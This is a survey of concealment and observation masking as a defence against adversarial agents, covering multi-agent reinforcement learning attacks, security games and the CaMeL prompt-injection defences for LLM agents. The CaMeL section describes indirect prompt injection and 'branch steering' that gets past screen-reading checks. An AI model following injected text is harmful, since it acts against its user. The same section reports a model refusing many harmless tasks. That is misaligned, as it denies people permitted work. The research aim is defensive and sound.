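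In the same interview, Gleave suspected that the attack would be hard in a very simple world where the adversary controls only its own two coordinates. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a very similar world. A robot carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The human cannot touch the robot, so it can affect the robot only through what the robot observes, and the experiment needs no mask to isolate that effect. The robot receives exact positions for everything, which also rules out faulty perception.

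Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who moved at random, then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. Every robot scored close to the maximum of 6 points with the random human. The adversaries lowered a robot's average score by as much as 126%, which put it below zero because every timestep subtracts a small penalty. The adversarial human typically loitered near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped moving. This kind of attack therefore does not require a high-dimensional view of the adversary, although such a view may make it easier.

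Gaps in training look like a better explanation, at least in this world. A human who picks a new direction at every step rarely gets far. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who walked 5 to 15 steps before turning, and so covered more of the map. No adversary in their comparison pushed the average of any of these robots below 5.27. The robots still used the human's position, so their robustness did not come from learning to ignore it. Lim and Soh hypothesise that the robots had learned to respond correctly to a wider range of positions.

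### What happened when another team repeated the test

The Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an undated blog post without peer review, repeats the masking test with the same released robots and newly trained adversaries. A search for further replications, including from 2025 and 2026, found none. The table shows how often the first defender in each game won, with its full view and then with the mask.

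| Defender | Against its adversary | Against a normal opponent | Against a motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass runner | 30.1% → 99.4% | 48.9% → 25.1% | 98.8% → 98.8% |
| Kick and Defend kicker | 38.4% → 37.5% | 58.1% → 4.2% | 60.4% → 0.5% |
| Sumo Humans wrestler | 37.4% → 16.8% | 14.5% → 6.0% | 11.9% → 9.8% |
| Sumo Ants wrestler | 60.2% → 33.2% | 39.4% → 8.8% | 68.1% → 43.0% |

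The result for You Shall Not Pass held up, but it is narrower evidence than it seems because Bansal and colleagues released only one runner for this game, so both teams tested the same network. The post's text also reports that performance against the normal blocker fell from 50.9% to 19.3%, which doesn't match its table.

In the other games, masking usually made the defender worse, even against the adversary. The Safe RL Team attributes this to how it built the mask. The defender observes its opponent's position relative to its own, so freezing that value makes the opponent seem to move with the defender. The team says that Gleave and colleagues instead updated the relative position as the defender moved, which would make the imaginary opponent seem to stand still. In their paper, Gleave and colleagues report only that they used a static value, so this explanation is plausible but needs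 checking against their code.

The kicker's results show how a bad mask can mislead. Against the adversary, the kicker won about as often with the mask as without it. But the masked kicker almost never beat a goalie that did nothing. The mask had ruined its play, so the similar win rates don't show whether the attack works through observation. The procedure therefore needs a fifth step, which is to test the masked defender against a motionless opponent and continue only if it can still do its job.

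### Reading the result

If the defender recovers fully when the observations are masked, as the runner did, the attack depended on the defender seeing them. The designer can then look for a way to correct the defender's response to those observations, or consider hiding them.

If the defender does not recover and the mask has not ruined its play, the adversary may be interfering physically. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner and attacked it again, the new blockers tripped it by lying in its path. A record of contacts between the two bodies would reveal this. If there is no contact, the more likely cause is a strategic weakness, a habit that loses regardless of what the defender sees. The rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock loses to constant paper even when blindfolded, because its choices never depended on the opponent's moves.

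Partial recovery is harder to interpret, but the motionless opponent helps here too. Suppose a defender wins 20% of games against the adversary with a full view and 60% with the mask. If the masked defender also wins only 60% against a motionless opponent, the mask has probably removed the whole attack, and the remaining losses come from not seeing the opponent. If it wins 95% against the motionless opponent, the adversary still has some other way to do harm, which might be physical contact or an input the mask doesn't cover. For example, a goalie that touches the ball changes the kicker's view of both the ball and the goalie.

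It was easy to choose which inputs to overwrite in tests with these robots, because the opponent's joint positions have their own part of the input. Gleave and colleagues list this simple link between the adversary's actions and the defender's observations as a limitation of their work. With a camera image, the designer would first have to decide which pixels the adversary affects, including by casting shadows or blocking things from view.

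*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) runs the reverse test, blinding the trained adversary to the defender by setting that part of its input to zero. The paper's adversaries, which use a second network that learns to imitate the defender, generally outperformed adversaries trained by other methods under this handicap. The experiment measures how much an adversary relies on watching its target, so it is relevant to concealment, but it cannot show whether what the defender saw misled it.

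Even a full recovery does not make the masked defender secure, because the adversary in the test learned to beat an unmasked one. An attacker who knows about the mask can train a new adversary against the masked runner, starting from the normal blocker, which already beats that runner in 78% of games without being trained to.

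## Choosing what to hide from the defender

The mask on the You Shall Not Pass runner was crude because it hid everything about the blocker for the whole game. A designer who wants to use a mask as a lasting defence can hide only some inputs and give each member of a team its own mask. The designer can also fix the mask or draw it at random, and can set it before play or let it change during play. In a game of capture the flag, whether masks help or hurt the defenders depends on these choices.

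### A planner that gives each defender its own map

In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026), a team of defenders guards flags from attackers on a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). At each step, every agent stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring vertex. An attacker that comes within a set distance of a flag scores a capture and leaves the game, but the flag remains for other attackers to capture. A defender that comes close enough to an attacker tags it, and both leave the game. The attackers try to maximise the number of captures and the defenders try to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum.

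All the defenders follow one fixed rule, such as "take the shortest path to the nearest attacker, and stay put if there is none to chase". The attackers can choose from a library of rules. The defence cannot change its rule, but a central planner can change the map each defender receives.

A *visibility profile* is a list of these maps, one for each of the $n$ defenders:

$$p = (S_1, \dots, S_n).$$

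Each map $S_i$ contains some of the graph's vertices and all the edges between them. It must be connected, and it must include the defender's own starting point, at least one flag and at least one attacker's starting point. Otherwise the map might not contain a game to which the fixed rule can be applied. The planner sets the profile before the game and cannot alter it later.

Under the profile, a defender can neither see agents outside its map nor move there. Frost and colleagues did not test these two restrictions separately, so some of the benefit they report may come from limiting movement rather than from hiding information.

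The planner chooses a profile while the attackers choose a rule $\pi_a$, and neither side sees the other's choice. Both may randomise. If $J(\pi_a, p)$ is the expected number of captures, the planner wants the probabilities $y$ over profiles that solve

$$\min_{y}\,\max_{z}\,\sum_{p}\sum_{\pi_a} y(p)\,J(\pi_a,p)\,z(\pi_a),$$

where $z$ gives the attackers' probabilities over their rules. A computer can solve a small game of this kind exactly, but there are far too many profiles to list. With two defenders and 200 vertices, the upper bound is $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$. The *double-oracle* method instead starts with a tiny version of the game and adds only the options that matter:

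1. Start with one profile, which gives every defender the full view, and one attacker rule picked at random.
2. Solve this small game for both sides' equilibrium probabilities.
3. Find the profile that does best against the attackers' current probabilities, and the attacker rule that does best against the planner's.
4. Add both to the small game and solve it again. Stop when no new attacker rule comes in and the number of captures has settled.

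Finding the attackers' best rule is easy because the library in the experiments holds only three rules. To find a profile, Frost and colleagues train a neural network that starts with the full view. At each step, it either deletes one vertex from one defender's map or stops. Its main reward is minus the number of captures in a simulated game. The network may miss the best profile, so the solution is usually approximate. However, a profile with zero captures must be a best response if the simulations estimate captures accurately, because captures cannot fall below zero.

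### A defender that waits because it cannot see

The smallest experiment uses a grid of 12 vertices with one flag, one attacker and one defender, each starting in a corner. The defender chases the nearest attacker. The attacker follows one of three rules: go straight to the flag, head for the flag while keeping away from the defender, or look up to five steps ahead and weigh how near the flags and defenders are. With full view, the attacker captures the flag every time under the first two rules and never under the third.

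The planner's first mask removes two vertices from the defender's map and stops only the evasive attacker, while the next mask stops only the direct one. If the planner uses each mask half the time, it concedes 0.5 captures on average against either attacker. After more rounds, the planner finds two masks that each stop both attackers, and expected captures fall from 1 to 0.

Some of these masks work because the defender's rule makes it hold its position when it cannot see an attacker. Hiding the attacker at a critical moment stops the defender from chasing it and leaves the defender better placed to make the tag. An ideal defender would wait there even with the attacker in full view, so the mask compensates for a poor fixed rule. A designer who could edit the rule might simply specify when the defender should wait.

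Frost and colleagues then moved to street maps with two attackers and two defenders, using ten random starting arrangements for each test. Besides the chasing rule, they tried a rule for patrolling between well-connected vertices near the flags. For the random masks, they generated 100 valid profiles per arrangement and let the attackers choose their best rule. The table shows average captures out of a possible two.

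| Defenders' rule | Map | Full view | Random masks | Chosen masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 100 vertices | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrolling | 100 vertices | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrolling | 200 vertices | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

Chosen masks prevented between 38% and 54% of the captures. The search starts from the full view and can fall back on it, so the chosen masks should do at least as well. The evidence for choosing masks is therefore the size of the improvement, which is uncertain because results varied widely across only ten arrangements. Random masks did worse than the full view in two rows and made almost no difference in the other, so hiding things at random does not produce the benefit.

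The masks helped patrolling, the weaker rule, more than they helped chasing. With full observation, chasing is much better than patrolling on the 100-vertex map, but with chosen masks the two perform almost equally well.

All these results concern three attacker rules that the planner could practise against. Nobody trained a new attacker against the masked team, but one run on the 200-vertex map suggests that such an attacker might get through. The patrolling defenders let both attackers through at first and stopped both with the final profile. In between, the planner twice reached zero captures, and each time another attacker rule from the library brought captures back up. A new attacker would be another rule that the planner had not prepared for. Frost and colleagues call this overfitting to known attackers a critical limitation.

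### Voting over random subsets of messages

The capture-the-flag planner can tailor its masks because it knows the attackers' rules. Random masks are useful when a team of agents exchanges messages without knowing which ones an attacker has corrupted. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) combines many random masks in a method called the Ablated Message Ensemble.

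In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives $N-1$ messages at every step. The attacker can change up to $C$ of these in any way, and the receiver cannot tell which ones. During attack-free training, the agent acts on its own observations and a random group of $k$ messages. Once deployed, it runs the same policy on every possible group of $k$ messages and takes the action chosen most often. If the action is a set of numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints, the agent takes the median of each number across the groups. The agent therefore uses all the messages, even though it ignores most of them each time it runs the policy.

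With ten agents and groups of two, there are 36 possible groups. If two of the nine messages are corrupt, 21 groups are clean and 15 contain at least one bad message. An action with 16 votes or more must therefore have the support of at least one clean group. In general, the winning number of votes $u_{\max}$ has to satisfy

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

The right-hand side counts the groups that the attacker can influence. When the inequality holds, the agent takes an action that its policy would also choose from some group of honest messages. If the paper's conditions hold at every step, the agent's total reward is at least the lowest that the policy could earn from random groups of honest messages. This guarantee is modest because that lowest reward may be poor, and a split vote gives no guarantee.

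For numerical actions, more than half the groups must be clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Each number in the action then lies between values from clean groups. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving speeds, where 45 mph is safe if honest messages lead to 40 and 50. But if some groups lead to passing an obstacle on the left and others to passing it on the right, the median might steer into the obstacle.

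The paper states that the method can withstand corruption of fewer than half the messages. For numerical actions, it can reach that limit when each group contains a single message, so a team of ten agents could tolerate four corrupt messages out of nine. Groups of two tolerate only two, because three corrupt messages would leave 15 of the 36 groups clean, which is less than half. Larger groups give the policy more information for each decision, and in the experiments they earned more reward without an attack. The designer has to weigh these benefits against the number of corrupt messages the team can survive.

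Using groups also requires more computation. With ten agents and groups of two, each agent must run the policy 36 times per step. With twenty agents and groups of three, it would have to run it 969 times. An agent can save time by sampling only some of the groups, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

Sun and colleagues tested groups of two messages in a food-gathering game with nine agents and an inventory-management game with ten. Their strongest attackers used reinforcement learning to minimise the defended agent's reward. With one or two corrupt messages, the defended agent earned about as much as it did without an attack. Agents without the defence lost a lot of reward, and so did agents that had trained against learned attackers while reading every message. Some of these agents did worse than an agent that received no messages. The defended agents still earned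 more than the others with three corrupt messages, although the guarantee no longer applied.

This is stronger evidence than the capture-the-flag results, because the attackers adapted to their target. But the method needs several sources that report overlapping information, and most of them must be honest. The runner in You Shall Not Pass has only one opponent and no honest source to outvote it.

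### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A language-model agent may read emails, web pages and messages written by the party it is dealing with. That party then controls part of the agent's input, as the blocker does in You Shall Not Pass. In *indirect prompt injection*, the text contains instructions that the model may follow instead of its user's.

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a masking defence that divides the agent's work between two models. One model plans and can use tools, such as an email account, but never sees untrusted text. The other reads that text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and extends it to teams of agents.

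Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be emailed to a colleague. The planning model reads only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the reading model summarise them and emails the summary. A separate interpreter runs the program, and the planning model never sees the notes. Instructions hidden in the notes might spoil the summary but cannot add a step to the program.

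CaMeL also labels each piece of data by its origin and can check a security policy before using a tool, for instance to stop private data from reaching someone who should not have it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the programs are written in a subset of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to guarantee where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

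The full-observation alternative is to let one model read everything and train it to distinguish its user's instructions from text with less authority. This model can change its plan when it reads something unexpected, but its protection depends on what it has learned and is not firmly guaranteed.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that masking each agent separately does not protect a team. A coordinating agent may include untrusted text in its instructions to another agent, whose planner then treats the text as trusted. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

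They compared the designs on 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, messaging and travel, and on 949 attacked versions of those tasks. None of the designs used additional security policies. In the table, "separate" means that each agent has its own CaMeL mask, and "team" means multi-CaMeL. The task completion figures are for the tasks without attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeed: full view / separate / team | Tasks completed: full view / separate / team |
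|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the test resembles an attack, which partly explains its low completion rates. Of the 45 tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91.1% with full view and 84.4% with either mask.

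For GPT-5.5, the team mask lowered task completion by about 20 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. This does not show that GPT-5.5 can read anything safely. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks in the test may have been too weak, and they cite a large public competition in 2026 in which every frontier model tested was vulnerable to some attacks. The team mask protects through the structure of the system, so it does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

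For GPT-4.1, the team mask prevents many attacks but also removes most of the agent's usefulness. Suppose 1 task in 100 comes with an attack, and attacks do not otherwise affect completion. By a rough calculation, the mask is then worth using for GPT-4.1 only if a successful attack does more harm than about 150 completed tasks do good. For Claude Fable 5, the threshold is about 1,100 tasks. An attack on an agent that can move large sums of money might well do that much harm, but an attack on one that sorts a reading list probably would not.

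How much masking lowers performance also depends on the task. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the team mask reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate only from 87.5% to 79.5%.

Masking is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the next click usually depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with branches for expected situations, such as a pop-up that needs closing. A separate model reads the screen and supplies the information the program needs. These programs average about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for simpler office tasks.

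Foerster and colleagues report that this design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The figure comes from the 109 tasks that an unmasked Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the masked agent solved 28% of those tasks. The unmasked agent was limited to 15 steps per task, and its published score with 50 steps is much higher.

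Fides also keeps the untrusted content from the planner, but has the planner choose one action at a time. On 60 tasks, Fides solved 33% with one attempt and 67% with five, against 42% and 65% for a CaMeL agent that wrote its whole plan in advance. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unmasked agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. Planning during the task therefore brought little benefit for the extra tokens, since the planner still could not read what the screen showed.

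### How masks fail

**Lost coordination.** Agents on a team often rely on seeing one another, so a visibility profile that hides a defender's teammates may disrupt coordination that its fixed rule depends on. In the industrial tasks, some agents could not find data for the machine or dates in the request and returned data for something similar. The coordinating agent had written its program before seeing the reply, so it carried on with the wrong data. However, *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) found that its attacks on messages were generally more effective against teams that shared their full observations than against teams that had learned what to send.

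A mask can confuse a defender that has never encountered one, as happened with the kicker that could no longer score against a motionless goalie. Sun and colleagues avoid this by training the policy on the same kind of random message groups it will receive in use. A planner that cannot see the results of its actions needs a different kind of preparation. The CaMeL teams performed reasonably only after Peters-Gill and colleagues added descriptions of each tool's output format. On the computer tasks, Foerster and colleagues gave the planner detailed guidance and a way to check the state of the screen before acting. The agent then solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, up from 11.

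Attackers can still influence a CaMeL agent through what its reading model reports. Someone who controls part of the screen can cause a false report and so influence which branch of the program runs, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. The attacker cannot add a new action, but a planned one may be enough, such as closing a pop-up that is really an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues found that versions of their attacks got past defences that check the report against the page's underlying code and defences that check it against another model's reading of the screen.

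CaMeL's security policies are hard to apply in this setting. A policy can check an email's recipient, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and the same action might log the user in or delete a file.

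## Hiding the defender's position, choices and policy from the adversary

Hiding information from the adversary, rather than from the defender, cannot hurt an ideal defender in a zero-sum game. How much it helps depends on what the defender hides and how long it must stay hidden.

A choice, such as which door a guard watches tonight, has to stay secret only until the adversary acts, and the defender can choose again tomorrow. A fact about the state, such as the defender's position or a poker hand, may have to stay secret for longer, and the defender can reveal it by acting on it. A fixed policy is the hardest to keep secret, because an adversary can study it over many games.

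### Hiding a choice

Suppose a guard can protect one of two targets and an attacker picks one to attack. The guard loses 1 if the attacker picks the unguarded target and nothing otherwise. A guard who always protects the same target loses 1 every time to an attacker who knows the habit. A guard who chooses by tossing a coin loses 0.5 on average, even if the attacker knows about the coin, as long as it can't see how the coin landed.

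Now suppose the attacker sees the guard's position with probability $q$. The average loss is

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q.$$

The guard's best strategy is still to toss a fair coin, because favouring one target increases its losses when the attacker sees nothing and does not reduce them when the attacker sees everything. But the benefit of randomising shrinks steadily as $q$ rises, reaching zero at $q = 1$.

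This calculation assumes that the attack is instantaneous. In patrolling games, an attack takes time and the guard may come back before it is finished, so an attacker who sees exactly where the guard is can still fail. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) draw this contrast in *Security Games with Information Leakage* before turning to the harder case of instantaneous attacks on many targets.

### When seeing one target reveals the others

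Xu and colleagues study a model in which a defender assigns $k$ guards to $n$ targets. The attacker knows how often the defender uses each arrangement, and sometimes also learns whether one particular target is currently guarded. In one version, each target leaks this information with a known probability. In the other, the attacker chooses a target to watch and has a fixed probability of learning whether it is guarded.

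Their example is a zero-sum game with four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 when the target has a guard and loses 2 when it doesn't. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 with a guard and loses 1 without. Without leaks, the defender should guard targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. The defender's average payoff is then zero whichever target is attacked. For target 1, it is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0.

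Many different schedules produce this coverage. They are equally good when no information leaks, but not when the attacker can always see target 1.

| Schedule | Defender's average, no leak | Defender's average, target 1 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Same coverage, spread over all six pairs of targets | 0 | −0.89 |
| Always guard 1, and add 2, 3 or 4 at random | −0.33 | −0.33 |

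Under the first schedule, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 can infer that targets 3 and 4 are empty. Spreading the guards over all six pairs of targets weakens that inference. The last schedule always guards target 1 and sends the second guard to target 2 with probability 5/9, or to target 3 or 4 with probability 2/9 each. The leak is then useless to the attacker, who always sees target 1 guarded. Xu and colleagues report that this schedule is optimal when target 1 always leaks.

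The schedule that makes the leak worthless loses 0.33 even on nights when nothing leaks. If target 1 leaks with probability $p$, the spread-out schedule loses $8p/9$ on average, so it is the better of the two when $p < 3/8$, although some third schedule might beat both.

Leaks also make the best schedule much harder to compute. Without them, the defender needs only one number per target, the probability of guarding it. With them, it matters how often two targets have guards on the same night. Let $x_{ij}$ be the probability that targets $i$ and $j$ both have guards, and $x_{ii}$ the probability that $i$ does. Let $r_j$ and $c_j$ be the defender's payoffs when the attacker strikes $j$ and finds it guarded or unguarded. The nights on which the attacker sees a guard at $i$ then contribute

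$$\min_j \left[\, r_j x_{ij} + c_j (x_{ii} - x_{ij}) \,\right]$$

to the defender's average.

Not every table of pairwise probabilities corresponds to a real schedule for $k$ guards. Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best achievable table is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They show that a method for finding it could also solve the hard problem of choosing the $k$ points in a network that have the most links among them. Listing every arrangement is impractical too, since 20 guards and 40 targets allow about 138 billion.

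The problem becomes manageable if only a few targets can leak, because the hardest step then requires checking only the combinations of guarded and unguarded targets among those few. Three such targets give eight combinations. Blocking the attacker's view of most targets therefore both reduces leaks and makes the defender's schedule feasible to compute.

### Using a secret without giving it away

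An adversary who sees a guard's coin toss today learns nothing about tomorrow's toss, but can learn a lasting secret by watching the guard act on it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s with repeated games such as the following one.

In each round, the defender picks a row and the adversary picks a column, and the adversary pays the defender the number in that cell. A fair coin decides before the first round whether they will use matrix $A$ or matrix $B$ throughout:

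$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the defender learns which payoff matrix the game uses. Both players see each other's moves after every round, but the adversary doesn't see the payoffs until the end.

The defender's obvious plan, playing the top row in $A$ and the bottom row in $B$, reveals the matrix in the first round. The defender earns 1/2 on average in that round, because the adversary doesn't yet know which column to avoid. From then on, the adversary picks the right-hand column in $A$ or the left-hand column in $B$, and the defender earns nothing.

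If the defender ignores the secret and picks rows by coin toss, it earns 1/4 in every round and the adversary learns nothing. Over ten rounds that comes to 2.5, compared with 0.5 for the obvious plan. A defender who knows when the game will end can do slightly better by ignoring the secret for nine rounds and using it in the tenth, for a total of 2.75.

If each 1 is replaced with −1, the defender should instead use its secret, playing the bottom row in $A$ and the top row in $B$. These rows contain only zeros, so the defender loses nothing. The adversary learns the matrix immediately but cannot exploit this knowledge. If the defender ignored the secret, it would lose 1/4 a round.

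Aumann and Maschler found a general rule that covers both games. Let $u(p)$ be what the defender can guarantee per round while ignoring the secret, if the adversary believes that the matrix is $A$ with probability $p$. Revealing information moves this belief. If the defender moves it to $p_i$ with probability $\lambda_i$, the new beliefs must average out to the old one. In a very long game, the best average per round is

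$$\max \sum_i \lambda_i\, u(p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i = p.$$

In the original game, $u(p) = p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 at even odds and zero when the adversary is certain, so the defender should reveal nothing. With the signs reversed, $u(p) = -p(1-p)$, which is highest when the adversary is certain, so the defender should reveal everything. In other games, the defender does best by revealing part of the secret.

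A defender can sometimes protect a secret by adding a second one. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which Don wants to compare his wealth with Alice's without letting her learn his. A trusted server makes the comparison, but Alice may intercept the answer, and she can submit any figure she likes. For simplicity, both figures are 0 or 1.

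If the server always reports whether Don's figure is at most Alice's, she can submit 0 and learn his figure exactly. Don can instead secretly choose at random between asking that question and asking whether his figure is at least hers. He can still interpret the answer because he knows which question he chose. If Alice starts with even odds, her chance of guessing Don's figure correctly drops from 100% to 75%. Don has to hide his choice of question, even though it isn't sensitive in itself, because Alice could use it to interpret the answer.

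### Attackers that cannot see their targets

Hiding the defender's position helps only if the adversary needs to know it. Ma and colleagues tested pursuit games in which the adversary needed this information surprisingly little. The defenders are a team of predators, and the attacker controls the faster prey and tries to keep the catch rate low. The attacker trained against frozen predators while a mask hid each predator from the prey with a set probability, from 0 (full view) to 1 (no view).

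The SUB-PLAY attack trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators and switches between these policies during play. Some numbers come up rarely, so the policies for those numbers learn from experience gathered in similar situations. To decide how much experience to share, the attacker estimates how often each number will come up, either by calculating it beforehand or by counting occurrences.

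The table gives catch rates for two versions of the attack that use different learning algorithms, so only the changes within a column are meaningful.

| Chance that each predator is hidden | Agents learn separately, frequencies calculated beforehand | Agents learn jointly, frequencies counted during play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full view) | 0.489 | 0.606 |
| 0.25 | 0.401 | 0.725 |
| 0.50 | 0.477 | 0.697 |
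| 0.75 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| 1 (blind) | 0.543 | 0.687 |

Even the blind prey were effective at evading capture. The jointly trained predators caught about 90% of untrained prey that moved in straight lines and changed direction at random after collisions, but only 64% to 69% of blind prey trained by SUB-PLAY, depending on how the attacker estimated the frequencies. Across the six combinations of learning algorithm and estimation method that Ma and colleagues tried, blinding prey that had a full view raised the catch rate by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Limiting how far the prey could see also made little difference.

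The prey's behaviour suggests why. They ran for the edge of the map at top speed in different directions, then tried to slip past any predator that reached them. A fast runner can do most of this without knowing where its pursuers are, and can learn from the training reward alone that it works. The result may not hold for an attacker that has to find an unguarded door.

In the left-hand column, hiding a quarter of the information helped the attacker, and the catch rate fell from 0.489 to 0.401. Ma and colleagues suggest that slight masking simplifies the attacker's input, which makes learning easier, and propose that attackers might mask their own view early in training. But the catch rate dips in only three of the six combinations, and in the right-hand column it rises sharply. Differences between training runs could explain both changes, so it is safer to conclude that partial concealment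 had no reliable effect on these attackers.

Concealment may work better when the attacker doesn't expect it. Attackers trained with a full view did worse when Ma and colleagues tested them with predators hidden. But an attacker that expects the change can retrain, and SUB-PLAY needed only about 20,000 steps of play, or roughly 800 games.

### Attacking a poker player without seeing the cards

Cards are easier to hide than the position of a moving body. In Leduc, a miniature poker game, Kujur (2026), *When Actions Disappear*, compared attackers that could see the cards with attackers that could not. These attackers control the game environment rather than playing as opponents, and they remove legal moves before the player chooses. For example, a player with a strong hand might be unable to raise. The attacker learns by trial and error which moves to remove, but the player always has at least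 one left.

| Attacker | Player's average result per hand |
|---|---|
| Removes moves at random | −0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Learns from the bets and the public card | −1.71 ± 0.58 |
| Also sees the player's private card | −2.30 ± 0.39 |

In a similar test without an attack, the player averaged about −0.10. Hiding the private card seems to reduce the damage, but the last two ranges overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The attacker without the card still did clearly more harm than random removal.

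Kujur's analysis helps explain how. Forcing a player to take action $a_f$ in situation $h$ instead of the best action $a^*$ costs about

$$\rho(h)\,\bigl[\,Q(h,a^*) - Q(h,a_f)\,\bigr],$$

where $\rho(h)$ is how often play reaches that situation and $Q$ is the expected result of each action. An attacker that can't see the card can still learn which betting situations come up often, and where losing a move is expensive on average across all the cards the player might hold.

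An ordinary opponent cannot remove a player's moves, so this preprint is only indirect evidence of how much it helps to hide cards in a game. It is more relevant to software agents whose platform controls which tools they can use.

### Announcing a policy and hiding its choices

A defender can hide which action it will take while revealing the probability of each action. Most models of security games assume that the attacker knows these probabilities. In a zero-sum game, announcing the optimal probabilities does not hurt the defender. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move with equal probability does no worse on average if the opponent knows this. When the game is not zero-sum, an announcement can make the defender better off.

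Suppose the defender loses 1 for each night it patrols. If the attacker strikes on an unpatrolled night, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 1. If the attacker strikes on a patrolled night, the attacker loses 1 and does no damage.

If the defender keeps its policy secret and each side has to anticipate the other, then in the only equilibrium the defender patrols half the time and the attacker strikes one night in ten. The defender loses 1 a night on average, whether or not it patrols. If it instead announces that it will patrol on a randomly chosen 51% of nights, the attacker would lose 0.02 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack, and the defender loses only 0.51 a night on average.

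The announcement must be a binding commitment, because the defender would save money by skipping patrols once the attacker has given up. The nightly draw must also stay secret. If the attacker can see whether there is a patrol tonight, it will strike whenever there isn't one, and the defender can do no better than patrol every night at a cost of 1.

Secrecy is more valuable when the defender's resources vary. Suppose there are two targets, and the defender has one guard on half the nights and two guards on the rest. The attacker gains 2 and the defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds, and the attacker loses 1 if it fails. If the attacker can count the guards, it attacks only on one-guard nights. It gains 0.5 per attack on average, and the defender loses 0.25 a night overall. If the attacker can't count them, each target has a guard three-quarters of the time, so the attacker would lose 0.25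 per attack on average and stays away.

A defender who revealed both guards on the nights when it had two would lose this protection, because the attacker could infer from a night without a display that there was only one. The defender does best in this game by hiding the number of guards every night. Neither secrecy nor announcement is better in general, and a defender can combine them by publishing how it makes its choices while keeping its resources secret.

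### Hiding the policy itself

Cryptographers have long advised against relying on a secret design. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should still work if the enemy gets hold of it. Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system." Only the key should have to stay secret, since it is easy to change, and a frozen policy is more like the cipher's design than its key.

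*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) argues that Kerckhoffs's principle, which says a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works, assumes too much about attackers. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will find any workable attack. Real attackers also have limited ingenuity, so hiding how a system works might delay them. Pavlovic suggests programs whose workings are hard to reconstruct, but presents this as an idea still to be developed.

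Keeping a game-playing agent's network weights secret offers limited protection. An adversary may not need to practise against the real target, since Wang and colleagues found that their attack on one Go program also won some games against others. Limiting how many games a stranger can play might protect the agent more than keeping its weights secret. Changing the policy can also help. Ma and colleagues found that using a pool of policies often weakened attacks when the attacker could practise against only a third of the policies.

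Ma and colleagues also ran an attack that could train against six versions of the defenders saved at different points in their training. It achieved the lowest catch rate in 22 of 100 settings, while SUB-PLAY, which had no such access, did so in 65. The two attacks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of secrecy, but it does show that access to the defenders can matter less than the attack method.

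### Who finds the weakness first

Secrecy also keeps out people who would report a weakness rather than exploit it. Park and Park (2026) model this trade-off mathematically in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their model, good searchers report the weaknesses they find in systems, and malicious ones exploit them. Examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one costs $k$. The first searcher to find a weakness claims it, and more skilled searchers are more likely to be first.

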